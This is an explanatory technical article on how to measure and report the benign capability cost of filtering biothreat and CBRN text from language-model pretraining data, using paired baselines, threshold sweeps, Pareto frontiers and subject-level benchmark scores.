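# Reporting the capability cost of safety-motivated pretraining data filtering as a Pareto frontier

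## How filtering a training corpus can remove benign capability

Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous text from the corpus used to train a language model, so that the model never learns what that text would have taught. Typical targets are technical passages that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. These passages are closely related to ordinary science, so a filter that removes them can also remove useful knowledge. The filter's safety gain is the drop in the model's knowledge of the targeted material, and its capability cost is the drop in what the model can do for legitimate users. A developer who tries several filters gets a safety gain and a capability cost for each. One filter dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of results from filters that no other filter dominates.

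Published summaries differ on whether filtering reduces benign capability. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that filtered models resist later tampering "with no cost to performance on unrelated tasks". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) more cautiously states that filtering may also affect beneficial capabilities. Both statements can be true, because a filtered model can get worse at biology tasks while performing as well as before on law tasks. The measured loss depends largely on which tasks the experimenters chose and how they set up the comparison.

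### Training stages, filters and thresholds

During pretraining, a model reads a large amount of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "the capital of Kenya is", it should learn to predict "Nairobi". Many developers add a shorter annealing stage (also called midtraining), in which they restart the learning rate and give the model a richer mix of specialised text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) trained models on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then on 50 billion annealing tokens, half of them from sources such as academic papers, Wikipedia and instruction examples. A filter has to cover both stages, because a virology paper removed from the web pages may reappear among the academic papers.

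A document filter keeps or discards whole documents. If a long article on the flu season contains one paragraph on making a virus spread more easily, the filter discards the entire article. A token filter acts only on the offending words within a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests two ways of doing this. With loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens but receives no training signal from them. With removal, a placeholder replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them, but this leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

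Many filters use a classifier, a small model that scores how hazardous each piece of text is, and the developer removes text that scores above a chosen threshold. A page that scores 0.3 is kept at a threshold of 0.5 but removed at a threshold of 0.0105. O'Brien and colleagues used both thresholds. They ran the classifier only on documents that contained at least two terms from a keyword blocklist. The lower threshold removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, and the higher one removed 2.02%.

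Precision is the share of the removed text that belonged to the target, and recall is the share of the target text that the filter removed. Suppose a corpus holds 80 hazardous documents and a filter removes 100 documents, of which 60 are hazardous. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. Lowering the filter's threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, so a developer who tries to catch all the target text will lose a lot of harmless text.

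### Four routes to a capability cost

Filtering can remove benign text by mistake. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* contains 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from papers on biothreat topics, and the strictest filter discarded every document with two or more of them. The list includes the names of dangerous virus families, but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "taq dna polymerase", a common laboratory enzyme. O'Brien and colleagues measured 98% recall and 58% precision on a test set built from labelled scientific papers, and precision fell to 44% when they added web pages.

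Precision may be even lower on the real corpus. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, while the blocklist followed by the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94%. If the classifier is right, about eight of every nine documents the blocklist removed were harmless. That fraction is only a rough guide, because a classifier at that threshold will miss some hazardous text.

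Filters with no safety purpose can do the same on a larger scale. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection tested a standard set of web-quality rules on the technical web pages it had chosen to keep for Beam, its open-weight model. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in mathematics, code and science.

Some hazardous text also teaches a model something useful. A more precise filter would still remove it, because it is what the designers wanted removed. One sample question for the target knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* is which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist also needs to know. Removing toxic text may have a similar effect. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models trained on less of it were harder to align on toxic requests.

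Text targeted by a filter can also teach a model about related topics, and how much it teaches probably varies by field. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from amino-acid sequences. They identified viral sequences by database labels, so few other proteins were removed by mistake, and worse predictions on non-viral proteins would have suggested that the viral ones had taught something general. Filtering changed prediction loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats, compared with 0.36–0.44 nats on viral proteins for the models with 650 million parameters. English text on pathogens may well be harder to separate from general biology than viral proteins are from other proteins.

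Filtering reduces the amount of distinct text available for training. This matters little if a developer has more good text than the training run can use, but large runs can exhaust their best sources. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion distinct ones, and the average token of science and engineering text appeared 2.11 times. If a safety filter had removed a tenth of the distinct science and engineering tokens and the training total had stayed the same, that figure would have risen to about 2.34. Models generally learn less from repeated text than from new text, so the shortage can reduce capability in areas of science far from the filter's target.

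Running a classifier over a corpus uses compute that could have gone into training. O'Brien and colleagues put the total for their most compute-intensive pipeline at 0.83% of training compute, excluding the keyword search, which uses little compute and runs on CPUs. At their model size, that would have been enough to train on about 4.6 billion more tokens, on top of 550 billion. Roughly half of the filtering compute went on generating synthetic examples to train the classifier, and this part need not grow with the corpus. Comparing two finished models at equal token counts does not measure the compute used for filtering, so a developer has to report it separately.

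### The paired baseline and the replacement of removed text

To attribute a loss to the filter, an experimenter trains one model, the paired baseline, on the unfiltered corpus and another on the filtered corpus, keeping model size, number of training tokens and settings the same. The experimenter then subtracts the filtered model's score from the baseline's on each test. The difference is the safety gain on questions about target knowledge and the capability cost on benign tasks.

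Comparing a filtered model with some other published model would not isolate the effect of the filter. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, are weaker than other open models of similar size because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training early to save money. Anyone who compared the filtered model with those others would mistake the effect of shorter training for an effect of the filter.

The fixed recipe does not specify how to replace the tokens that a filter removes. If a filter removes 10 billion tokens from a corpus of 100 billion, matching the original token count requires another 10 billion.

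If an experimenter trains only on the 90 billion tokens that remain, the filtered model gets a tenth less training than its baseline and will tend to score lower on everything, including law and history. This inflates the measured capability cost and departs from the fixed training recipe.

Training the filtered model on its 90 billion tokens 1.11 times over makes its amount of training equal to the baseline's again. O'Brien and colleagues took this approach, training their filtered models for slightly more than one pass. However, the filtered model then gets more training on each remaining subject than the baseline did, which can raise its scores and hide a loss. Maiwald and colleagues also gave every model the same number of training steps. Their two largest filtered models were slightly better than the baselines at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch, by 0.73 and 0.60 percentage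 points. Additional training on non-viral sequences may be the reason. Repetition can also overstate the loss from filtering, because a developer with plenty of spare text would not need to repeat any, and the experiment would then include the effect of a data shortage that would not occur in practice.

The remaining choice is to bring in 10 billion fresh tokens from a larger pool, in which case the result depends on what they contain. General web pages would dilute the science in the corpus, and biology scores might fall for that reason alone. Text rich in benign biology would restore some of the benign capability lost with the target text. For one of their filters, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed annealing documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. That is sensible if a developer would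 do the same in production, but readers need to know that the measured capability loss then reflects both the filter and the replacement.

Small experiments can also miss the effects of a data shortage. A trial run uses only a small fraction of the corpus, so it has fresh text available even if the final run will have none left. Reflection addresses this with "data-limited subsampling", which cuts the data available to each trial in proportion to its number of training tokens, so that the small model repeats each source about as often as the final one will. A filtering experiment could apply the same method to both the baseline and the filtered corpus.

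Token filters also make it harder to compare training runs by token count. Loss masking keeps flagged tokens in the input but excludes them from the loss, so a masked run learns from fewer tokens than an unmasked run of the same length. A measured drop in capability is hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports the number of distinct tokens, the number the model learned from, and the origin of any replacement text.

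### The two common benchmarks

Researchers often use public multiple-choice tests to measure a model's hazardous knowledge and benign capability. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests proxy knowledge, meaning facts that are close to hazardous knowledge but safe enough to publish. Its biology section, WMDP-Bio, covers six topics, including dual-use virology and viral vector research. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) measures benign capability with questions on 57 school and professional subjects, including law, history, philosophy and the sciences.

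Both tests offer four answers to each question, so blind guessing scores 25%, and filtering can't lower the score much if the baseline is already near that level. O'Brien and colleagues trained their baseline until it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, so a filter could lower its score by about 25 points before it reached chance. Rathi and Radford, whose filtering targeted medicine, found that their smaller baselines did too poorly on multiple-choice questions to show whether filtering had an effect, so they relied on prediction loss for those sizes. A score above 25% doesn't prove knowledge either, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio.

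### What developers report

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes content filtering as a common but not standardized practice in dataset design. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several frontier developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it, or how they judged the result.

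The Beam report of November 2026 describes data preparation at length but doesn't measure how much safety filtering reduced the model's capability. Reflection says it removed duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit material, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Its filtering may therefore have caused little of the capability loss that biothreat filtering causes. One company's report is also weak evidence about what other companies measure but don't publish.

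Reflection can measure this cost. To test a change in its training recipe, the company trains a series of models of increasing size with the change and works out how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same prediction loss. It divides that by the compute actually used, and a ratio below 1 means the change made training less efficient. The company says it applied this standard to changes in the data mixture, so it could test a safety filter the same way.

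Reflection already publishes both sides of a trade-off for the model's behavior after training. Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, which Reflection says puts it on the Pareto frontier of those two measures. The report has no comparable pair of figures for the pretraining filter.

A developer who trained a filtered model and its paired baseline would have the missing figures, such as a drop in WMDP-Bio score for the safety gain and a drop in MMLU score for the capability loss. Points on one benchmark don't convert into points on the other, so the developer would still have to decide how to report the two results.

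## Plotting the safety gain against the capability cost

A developer who has tested several filters can plot them on a graph, with capability cost on one axis and safety gain on the other. The developer can then compare the filters on each axis separately, without deciding how much capability a given safety gain is worth. This is enough to reject some filters, but not to choose among the rest.

### Dominance and the frontier

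Let S(f) be the safety gain of a filter f, and let C₁(f), …, Cₖ(f) be its capability costs on k benign tests, all relative to the same paired baseline. Filter f dominates filter g if S(f) ≥ S(g), Cⱼ(f) ≤ Cⱼ(g) for every test j, and at least one of these inequalities is strict. Without the last condition, two filters with identical results would dominate each other. In *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, Emmerich and Deutz (2018) give the same definition for quantities to be minimised, so applying their version requires reversing the sign of the safety gain. They define the Pareto front as the set of non-dominated results among all attainable ones.

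If one filter has both a larger safety gain and a larger capability cost than another, neither dominates the other. A developer choosing between them has to decide whether the extra safety is worth the lost capability.

The four filters below are invented. All figures are percentage points lost relative to the paired baseline, so higher is better in the first column and worse in the other two.

| Invented filter | Safety gain (WMDP-Bio) | Cost in biology | Cost in law |
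|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 14 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 12 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 20 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Suppose first that biology is the only benign test. To find the frontier by hand, we sort the filters from lowest to highest capability cost and keep each one whose safety gain exceeds that of every filter before it. In this order, filters A, B, C and D gain 6, 14, 12 and 20 points. The frontier is A, B and D, because C gains less than B at a higher capability cost.

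The unfiltered baseline, with zero gain and zero cost, is also on this frontier. A filter with some gain and no cost would dominate it, and a developer who says that filtering doesn't reduce capability is claiming to have such a filter.

Adding the law test puts all four filters on the frontier. B loses 0.9 points in law and C loses only 0.3, so B no longer dominates C. A doesn't dominate C because its safety gain is smaller, and D doesn't because it loses more on both tests. An extra test can remove a filter from the frontier only if that filter had tied exactly with another on everything measured before. With twenty tests, almost every filter will do best on something, often by luck, and "Pareto optimal" will mean very little. Experimenters should therefore choose the tests before seeing the results.

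Whether a filter dominates the baseline can depend on which capabilities are tested. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models of four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, on a corpus of educational web pages. It removed the documents that a classifier ranked as most medical, up to 20% of all tokens. On held-out text of the kind the filter kept, prediction loss was 0.02–0.03 lower than the unfiltered baseline's at every size, probably because the filtered model read more such text in the same number of training steps. If that were the only capability axis, the filter would dominate the baseline. But prediction loss on the correct answers to exam questions rose by 1.24–1.39 for medical questions and by 0.30–0.49 for biology questions. With biology as a capability axis, neither the filter nor the baseline dominates.

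The choice of safety measure can also change which method dominates. The same experiments included RMU, which disrupts a finished model's internal representations of the target text, and DETER, which alternates ordinary training on the filtered corpus with steps that deliberately worsen the model's predictions on medical text. At the largest model size, RMU raised loss on medical questions by 4.69 and DETER raised it by 4.09, but RMU did more damage to biology (1.13 against 0.59), so neither dominates the other. Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker would have to train the model on to return it to the baseline's loss on medical articles. The count was 2.09 million for DETER and 0.15 million for RMU. By this safety measure, DETER dominates RMU, because it did no more damage on any of the three benign measures.

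### Sweeping a threshold

A developer can turn one classifier into a series of filters by adjusting its threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more text, which should raise both the safety gain and the capability cost, so the results trace a curve. Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds of their medical classifiers to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. They plotted loss on medical text against loss on biology text for token filtering and for document filtering. The token-filtering curve dominated, meaning that it had higher medical loss at the same biology loss.

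They set each threshold by the share of tokens it removed, which makes the settings easier to compare than if they had used raw classifier scores. Those scores have no common scale, so a threshold of 0.9 on one classifier may remove more text than a threshold of 0.1 on another.

Each point on such a curve requires its own pretraining run, because the filtering threshold determines the model's training data from the first step, and a developer can't remove what a finished model learned from particular documents. A sweep of ten thresholds therefore takes eleven runs, including the baseline.

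Researchers run sweeps on small models because each run takes much less compute. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 521 million parameters trains on about 10 billion tokens. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on 550 billion, so each took roughly 700 times as much compute. Eleven of the small runs together would take less than 2% of the compute of one large run.

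Sweeps also take much less compute when the filter acts on fine-tuning data, because every run can start from the same pretrained model. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) ranked examples from human-written conversations by how strongly each seemed to promote malicious behavior, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different shares of the safest ones. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 38 on a test of following instructions and about 0.5 on a 100-point scale of malice. Fine-tuning on all the data raised these scores to 67 and about 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the safest 5%, as ranked by their best method, gave scores of 67 and 0.8. To the precision of these figures, the 5% result dominates the full-dataset result.

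A developer can also trace a frontier while keeping the filter fixed. Glarou and Jaggi did this by varying the strength of DETER's suppression steps, again with one training run per setting.

Some published curves that look like threshold sweeps instead show checkpoints from a single training run. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from the English Wikipedia articles used to train a model with 254 million parameters. Their weak filter removed only the articles classified as biology, while their strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Their graph plots biology loss against loss on other subjects, with one line for each filter. Each line follows one training run through checkpoints saved at regular intervals, and a star marks the finished model. A reader who took the earlier checkpoints for other thresholds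 would mistake the effect of incomplete training for a trade-off.

### Gaps and noise in an observed frontier

Values read off a straight line between two points of a sweep may be wrong. Suppose that filters B and D in the invented example came from one classifier at two thresholds. A line from B (14 points of gain at a cost of 1.5) to D (20 points at a cost of 5.0) passes through 17 points of gain at a cost of 3.25. Nobody has trained that model, and an intermediate threshold might give only 15 points.

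Some evidence suggests that the true curve can sag in this way. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the target knowledge and leaving varying amounts of it in the filtered corpus. The model's loss on Spanish fell quickly when even a few Spanish stories remained. If hazardous science behaves similarly, most of the safety gain comes from removing the last few percent of the target text, and a filter that misses even a little of it will do much worse than a straight line suggests. Spanish may be an extreme case, since a few stories could teach a lot of its common vocabulary.

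A developer could get the average of B's and D's results by serving each to half the users, but anyone looking for hazardous knowledge would only need access to B. A staircase is the cautious way to draw the frontier. If the largest acceptable biology cost is 3 points, the best filter tested is B, with a gain of 14, and the graph stays at 14 until the cost reaches 5.

If every measurement were exact, the staircase would be a lower bound on the safety gain attainable at each capability cost. Filter B would show that a gain of at least 14 points is attainable for a biology cost of 1.5, and a better classifier, an untried threshold or different replacement text might gain more. A developer's claim that a filter is Pareto optimal covers only the filters in the comparison, whereas the frontier that Emmerich and Deutz define covers every filter that anyone could build.

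Measurement noise weakens even the lower bound. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, point out that one can't compute the true frontier from noisy results, because some results will look Pareto optimal only by luck. They demonstrated the problem on an artificial task, adding noise with a standard deviation of 5% of each objective's range. A search algorithm that ignored the noise kept testing designs close to the lucky ones and found a clumped frontier with little variety.

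*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) uses simulations to show how such points arise. Repeated measurements of the same design gave scattered results, and the points on the apparent frontier were the most favorable outliers. At higher noise levels, the apparent frontiers looked reasonable compared with the best known noise-free frontier, but evaluating the same designs again did not reproduce them.

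A filtering sweep has the same weakness. The more thresholds an experimenter tries, the more likely one is to appear on the frontier because of a lucky training run or set of questions. Retraining the models on the frontier with a new random seed would expose some of these lucky results, but each model would need another pretraining run.

### Anthropic's filtering study of August 2025

Anthropic published a threshold sweep for text that developers actually want to remove. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They scored every document in a pretraining corpus, discarded those above a threshold, and trained models from scratch on the rest.

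They tried six ways of scoring a document, counting two versions of one method separately:

- A small language model, fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text. They call this the finetuned constitutional classifier, after the "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful.
- A much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to flag anything that violates the constitution.
- The same large model with a second constitution that covers a different aspect of CBRN.
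- A comparison of two models' predictions. If a model specialised in CBRN text finds a document much easier to predict than an ordinary model does, the document is probably about CBRN. They specialised the model either by fine-tuning it or by putting harmful documents in its prompt.
- FastText, a simple and very cheap classifier based on single words and pairs of adjacent words.
- A list of names associated with CBRN, with each document scored by how densely those names occur in it.

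Chen and colleagues compared these classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A filter with 60% precision and 75% recall has an F1 score of 0.67, and a perfect filter scores 1. The prompted classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the finetuned one at 0.94. Chen and colleagues did not compute an F1 score for the list of names because it was meant to catch only some of the harmful text.

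These scores came from synthetic documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of the model without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. A classifier could do well on this test by separating two kinds of exam answer, without being good at spotting a hazardous paragraph in a long web page. Chen and colleagues also read samples of the real text that their filters flagged and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. That is some evidence of precision but little evidence about recall, because the samples exclude hazardous text that the filters missed.

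Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so every filter used the small finetuned classifier for the first scan. The pretraining experiments compared the finetuned classifier alone, followed by the prompted classifier, and alongside the list of names. For each filtered model, Chen and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same number of unfiltered examples. To keep the numbers equal, they drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so new text replaced what the filter removed.

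They first compared the three filters on CBRN questions and on the chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, because an overly strict filter lowered performance most on these questions. Adding the list of names didn't consistently improve the filter. Adding the prompted classifier made it worse, even though that classifier had the highest F1 score. The two-step filter left CBRN performance slightly higher than the unfiltered model's.

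Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt may be a poor way to convey a subtle definition of harm. The second step may also have cleared documents that the first had rightly flagged, the usual risk when two classifiers must agree. If a little leftover text restores much of the knowledge, as in the Spanish experiment, these mistakes could erase most of the gain. They wouldn't explain a rise above the baseline, which may be noise or an effect of the replacement text. A difference of 0.02 in F1 did not predict which filter would work better, and the experimenters had to train models to find out.

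They plotted the threshold curve for only the finetuned classifier against five benign measures: prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. Filtering did not seem to reduce performance on four of these. The mathematics results were noisier, with losses at some thresholds and improvements at others. Since CBRN filtering should have little to do with mathematics, these swings probably indicate roughly how much results varied by chance.

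Each of the five graphs shows CBRN performance against a single benign measure. A developer can't pick the best threshold from each graph separately, because a model has only one threshold, and a threshold on the frontier for code might be a poor choice for chemistry. In these graphs, low CBRN scores and high benign scores are good, so the best corner is the lower right. In the graphs from Rathi and Radford, which plot losses, the best corner is the upper left.

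### Two scales for retained capability

Chen and colleagues measured capability by multiple-choice accuracy on some tests and by perplexity on prose and code. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. To plot both measures on one graph, they converted each into a score where 1 means no change from the unfiltered model and higher means more retained capability.

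For multiple-choice questions, the score is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains:

score = (filtered accuracy − chance) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

For prose and code, it is based on the ratio of the two perplexities:

score = 2 − (filtered perplexity ÷ unfiltered perplexity)

If filtering leaves perplexity unchanged, the ratio is 1 and so is the score. If perplexity rises by 10%, the score is 0.9.

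A score of 0.9 can reflect a more serious loss under one formula than under the other, because their zero points differ. The accuracy scale reaches zero when the model does no better than guessing, while the perplexity scale reaches zero when perplexity has doubled, at which point the model still predicts text far better than chance. The perplexity score becomes negative if perplexity rises further.

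The drop in accuracy that a given accuracy score represents also depends on the baseline. A score of 0.9 means a drop of 0.9 percentage points for a model whose accuracy is 33.7% before filtering, but 3.5 points for one that starts at 60%. The perplexity score doesn't depend on the baseline in this way. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so the ratio of two perplexities depends only on the difference between the two losses. For small changes, the score is about 1 minus the increase in loss.

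The conversions below assume four answer choices, and the 60% baseline is invented.

| Score | Points lost from a 33.7% baseline | Points lost from a 60% baseline | Rise in perplexity | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.67 | 2.9 | 11.6 | 33% | 0.29 |
| 0 | 8.7 | 35.0 | 100% | 0.69 |

A rise of 0.05 in prediction loss is close to the largest rise in general loss that Glarou and Jaggi found in their main comparison, which was 0.06, so a score of 0.95 may not be trivial in every column. Readers of Anthropic's study would need these conversions to tell whether a small shift in the prose graph matters more than a small shift in the MMLU graph.

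### The 33% reduction

In a model that Chen and colleagues describe only as medium-sized, accuracy on the CBRN questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% at a threshold of 0.939, with no significant drop on any benign measure. Blind guessing scores 25%, so accuracy fell from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8. They report this 2.9-point drop as a 33% reduction (2.9 ÷ 8.7). Without the correction for chance, the reduction would be about 9% (2.9 ÷ 33.7).

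The correction is reasonable because it estimates the share of answers a model knows, assuming it guesses blindly on the other questions. A model with 33.7% accuracy would then know 11.6% of the answers, and one with 30.8% would know 7.7%. Under this assumption, the filter removed a third of the model's target knowledge, though the model had little of it to begin with.

Chance accuracy only approximates the score of a model with no relevant knowledge, because always picking the longest answer can beat chance, as it does on WMDP-Bio. If a model with no CBRN knowledge scored 28% on Anthropic's questions, the same two accuracies would give a reduction of 51%.

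The relative figure is also much less certain than it appears from the two accuracies. Chen and colleagues report ±0.4 points for each accuracy but don't define the ±. If these are independent standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57 points. On the same assumption, the retained share is 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67, with errors of 6.9% in the numerator and 4.6% in the denominator. These combine to √(6.9² + 4.6²) = 8.3% of 0.67, or about 0.055. The reduction is therefore 33% with a standard error of 5.5 points, and its 95% interval is roughly 22% to 44%.

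If the ±0.4 is a 95% interval, the range narrows to about 28–39%. Both models probably answered the same questions, which would narrow it further because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. But the ±0.4 may not include variation between training runs, which would widen it. Chen and colleagues also chose this filter and threshold after comparing several on the same tests, so the published result may be unusually good by chance.

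A fall in CBRN knowledge is still the most likely explanation, since the 2.9-point drop is about five times its standard error. How large the drop looks depends heavily on the starting accuracy. The next table varies only the starting accuracy, keeping the drop at 2.9 points and the standard error of each accuracy at 0.4. All the rows except the second are invented.

| Unfiltered accuracy | Filtered accuracy | Relative reduction | Standard error of the reduction |
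|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0% | 27.1% | 58% | 8.7 points |
| 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% | 5.5 points |
| 50.0% | 47.1% | 12% | 2.1 points |
| 70.0% | 67.1% | 6% | 1.2 points |

A modest drop can therefore be a large percentage reduction when the model is weak. At the 50% baseline in *Deep Ignorance*, the same drop would have been a reduction of only 12%. If a developer publishes both raw accuracies and the chance level, readers can calculate the reduction either way.

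The same magnification affects the benign tests. A medium-sized model that scores 33.7% on CBRN questions may not do much better on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. If it also scored 33.7% there, losing one point would lower its relative score to 0.89. With errors of ±0.4 on each accuracy, the standard error on that score would be about 0.06, so the experimenters could easily miss an 11% loss in the model's above-chance performance in the field most exposed to the filter.

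## Choosing capability tasks that detect collateral loss

Collateral loss is benign capability that a model lacks because the filter removed useful text along with the target text. A test can't detect this loss if its questions are unrelated to the removed text.

### Three conditions for a useful task

The task questions should require knowledge from text that the filter is likely to remove. A developer can check this by searching the corpus. Suppose a question asks what T4 DNA ligase does. This common laboratory enzyme joins pieces of DNA, and its name is on the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist. If 1,000 documents in the corpus explain the enzyme and the filter removes 900 of them, a filtered model may well answer incorrectly. If the filter removes only 50, the model will probably learn the answer from the other 950.

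The baseline should also score well above chance, because a model that was already guessing can't get much worse.

Finally, the task should not test the knowledge the filter is meant to remove. If it does, a lower score may mean the filter worked, and the experimenter will count the same change as both a safety gain and a capability loss.

It's hard to meet all three conditions at once. Questions close to the target depend most on the removed text, but they are also the most likely to test target knowledge.

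Besides MMLU, O'Brien and colleagues used three tests of common sense and reading. PIQA has questions about everyday physical tasks. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. The table applies the three conditions to a biothreat filter. Its percentages are the unfiltered model's scores in *Deep Ignorance*.

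| Test | Depends on text the filter removes? | Baseline well above chance? | Free of target knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Hardly | Yes (76%, chance 50%) | Yes |
| HellaSwag | Hardly | Yes (56%, chance 25%) | Yes |
| LAMBADA | Hardly | Yes (47%, chance near 0%) | Yes |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | In a few subjects | Yes (45%, chance 25%) | Mostly |
| MMLU high-school and college biology | Partly | Depends on the model | Mostly |
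| MMLU virology | Heavily | Depends on the model | No |

PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA can reveal broad damage, such as the effect of a shorter training run. But a model that matches its baseline on all three may still have lost a lot of biology knowledge.

LAMBADA scores can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two finished models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score rose by 9.7 points and the filtered model's by 7.6. Multiple-choice questions are unlikely to teach a model to follow a long passage, so the models may have just become better at giving the kind of answer the test expects. A difference of a few points on LAMBADA is therefore weak evidence about a filter.

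### Grouping tasks by distance from the target

A developer can group benign tasks by how close their subjects are to the filtered topic and report a separate score for each group. For a biothreat filter, the adjacent group would include general biology, immunology and microbiology. Chemistry, anatomy and clinical medicine would form a middle group, and law, history and everyday physical reasoning would form a distant one.

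The pattern across groups helps explain a loss. If the loss is largest in the adjacent group and fades with distance, the missing text is the likely cause. A similar loss in every group suggests that the filtered model was trained less than its baseline or differed from it in some other way.

Rathi and Radford divided part of MMLU into biology, other science and technical subjects, and everything else. Their token filters slightly reduced biology scores and had no visible effect on the other two groups. They counted anatomy and clinical knowledge as target subjects because they were filtering out medicine, but these subjects would be benign for a biothreat filter.

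O'Brien and colleagues used a subset of MMLU called MMLU-No-Bio to measure knowledge largely separate from the text they filtered. It leaves out virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology, but keeps anatomy, clinical knowledge, and college and professional medicine. Many of the removed scientific papers they sampled were about biomedicine and public health, so the medical subjects may be closer to the filtered text than the name "No-Bio" suggests. The share of each subject's documents that the filter removes would be a better measure of distance.

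### How a 57-subject average hides an adjacent loss

Suppose a filter lowers accuracy by 10 points in each of those four biology subjects and leaves the other 53 unchanged. If every subject counts equally, the MMLU average falls by 40 ÷ 57, or 0.7 points. Even if accuracy fell from 50% to chance in all four, the average would drop by less than 2 points.

Small gains in other subjects can cancel the loss in the average score. Filtered models often get extra training on the remaining text to match the baseline's token count. If this raised accuracy by one point in each of the other 53 subjects, the average would rise by 0.2 points despite the 10-point loss in biology, and the filtered model would appear slightly better than its baseline.

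*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reported results separately for some subjects close to the targeted ones. It tested CUT, an early version of the unlearning method RMU, which suppresses knowledge in a finished model rather than filtering its training data. CUT targeted hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after unlearning.

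| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| All 57 subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Virology fell to about chance in both models, while Zephyr's overall score fell by only 1.5 points. In its summary of *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety states that CUT left MMLU accuracy "nearly untouched", which is fair for Zephyr's average but omits the drop in virology. RMU also left the average almost unchanged, but in the paper itself Li and colleagues concluded that it "unlearns too much" because it removed introductory virology and computer security knowledge.

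Accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions also fell, from 44.2% to 40.5% in Zephyr and from 54.4% to 50.2% in Yi. Li and colleagues had not targeted chemistry because they weren't sure the safety benefit would justify the loss of general capability. Some of the drop may be noise, since the set has only 412 questions, but it suggests that related sciences need their own scores.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes its MMLU evaluation as focused on topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, but still measures retained capability by average accuracy. That average could hide a collapse in virology accuracy.

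These results don't predict how much damage filtering would do. Unlearning disrupts knowledge that a model already has, and the damage may spread differently from the effects of missing text. But the average is calculated the same way in both cases.

### Subjects that overlap with the target

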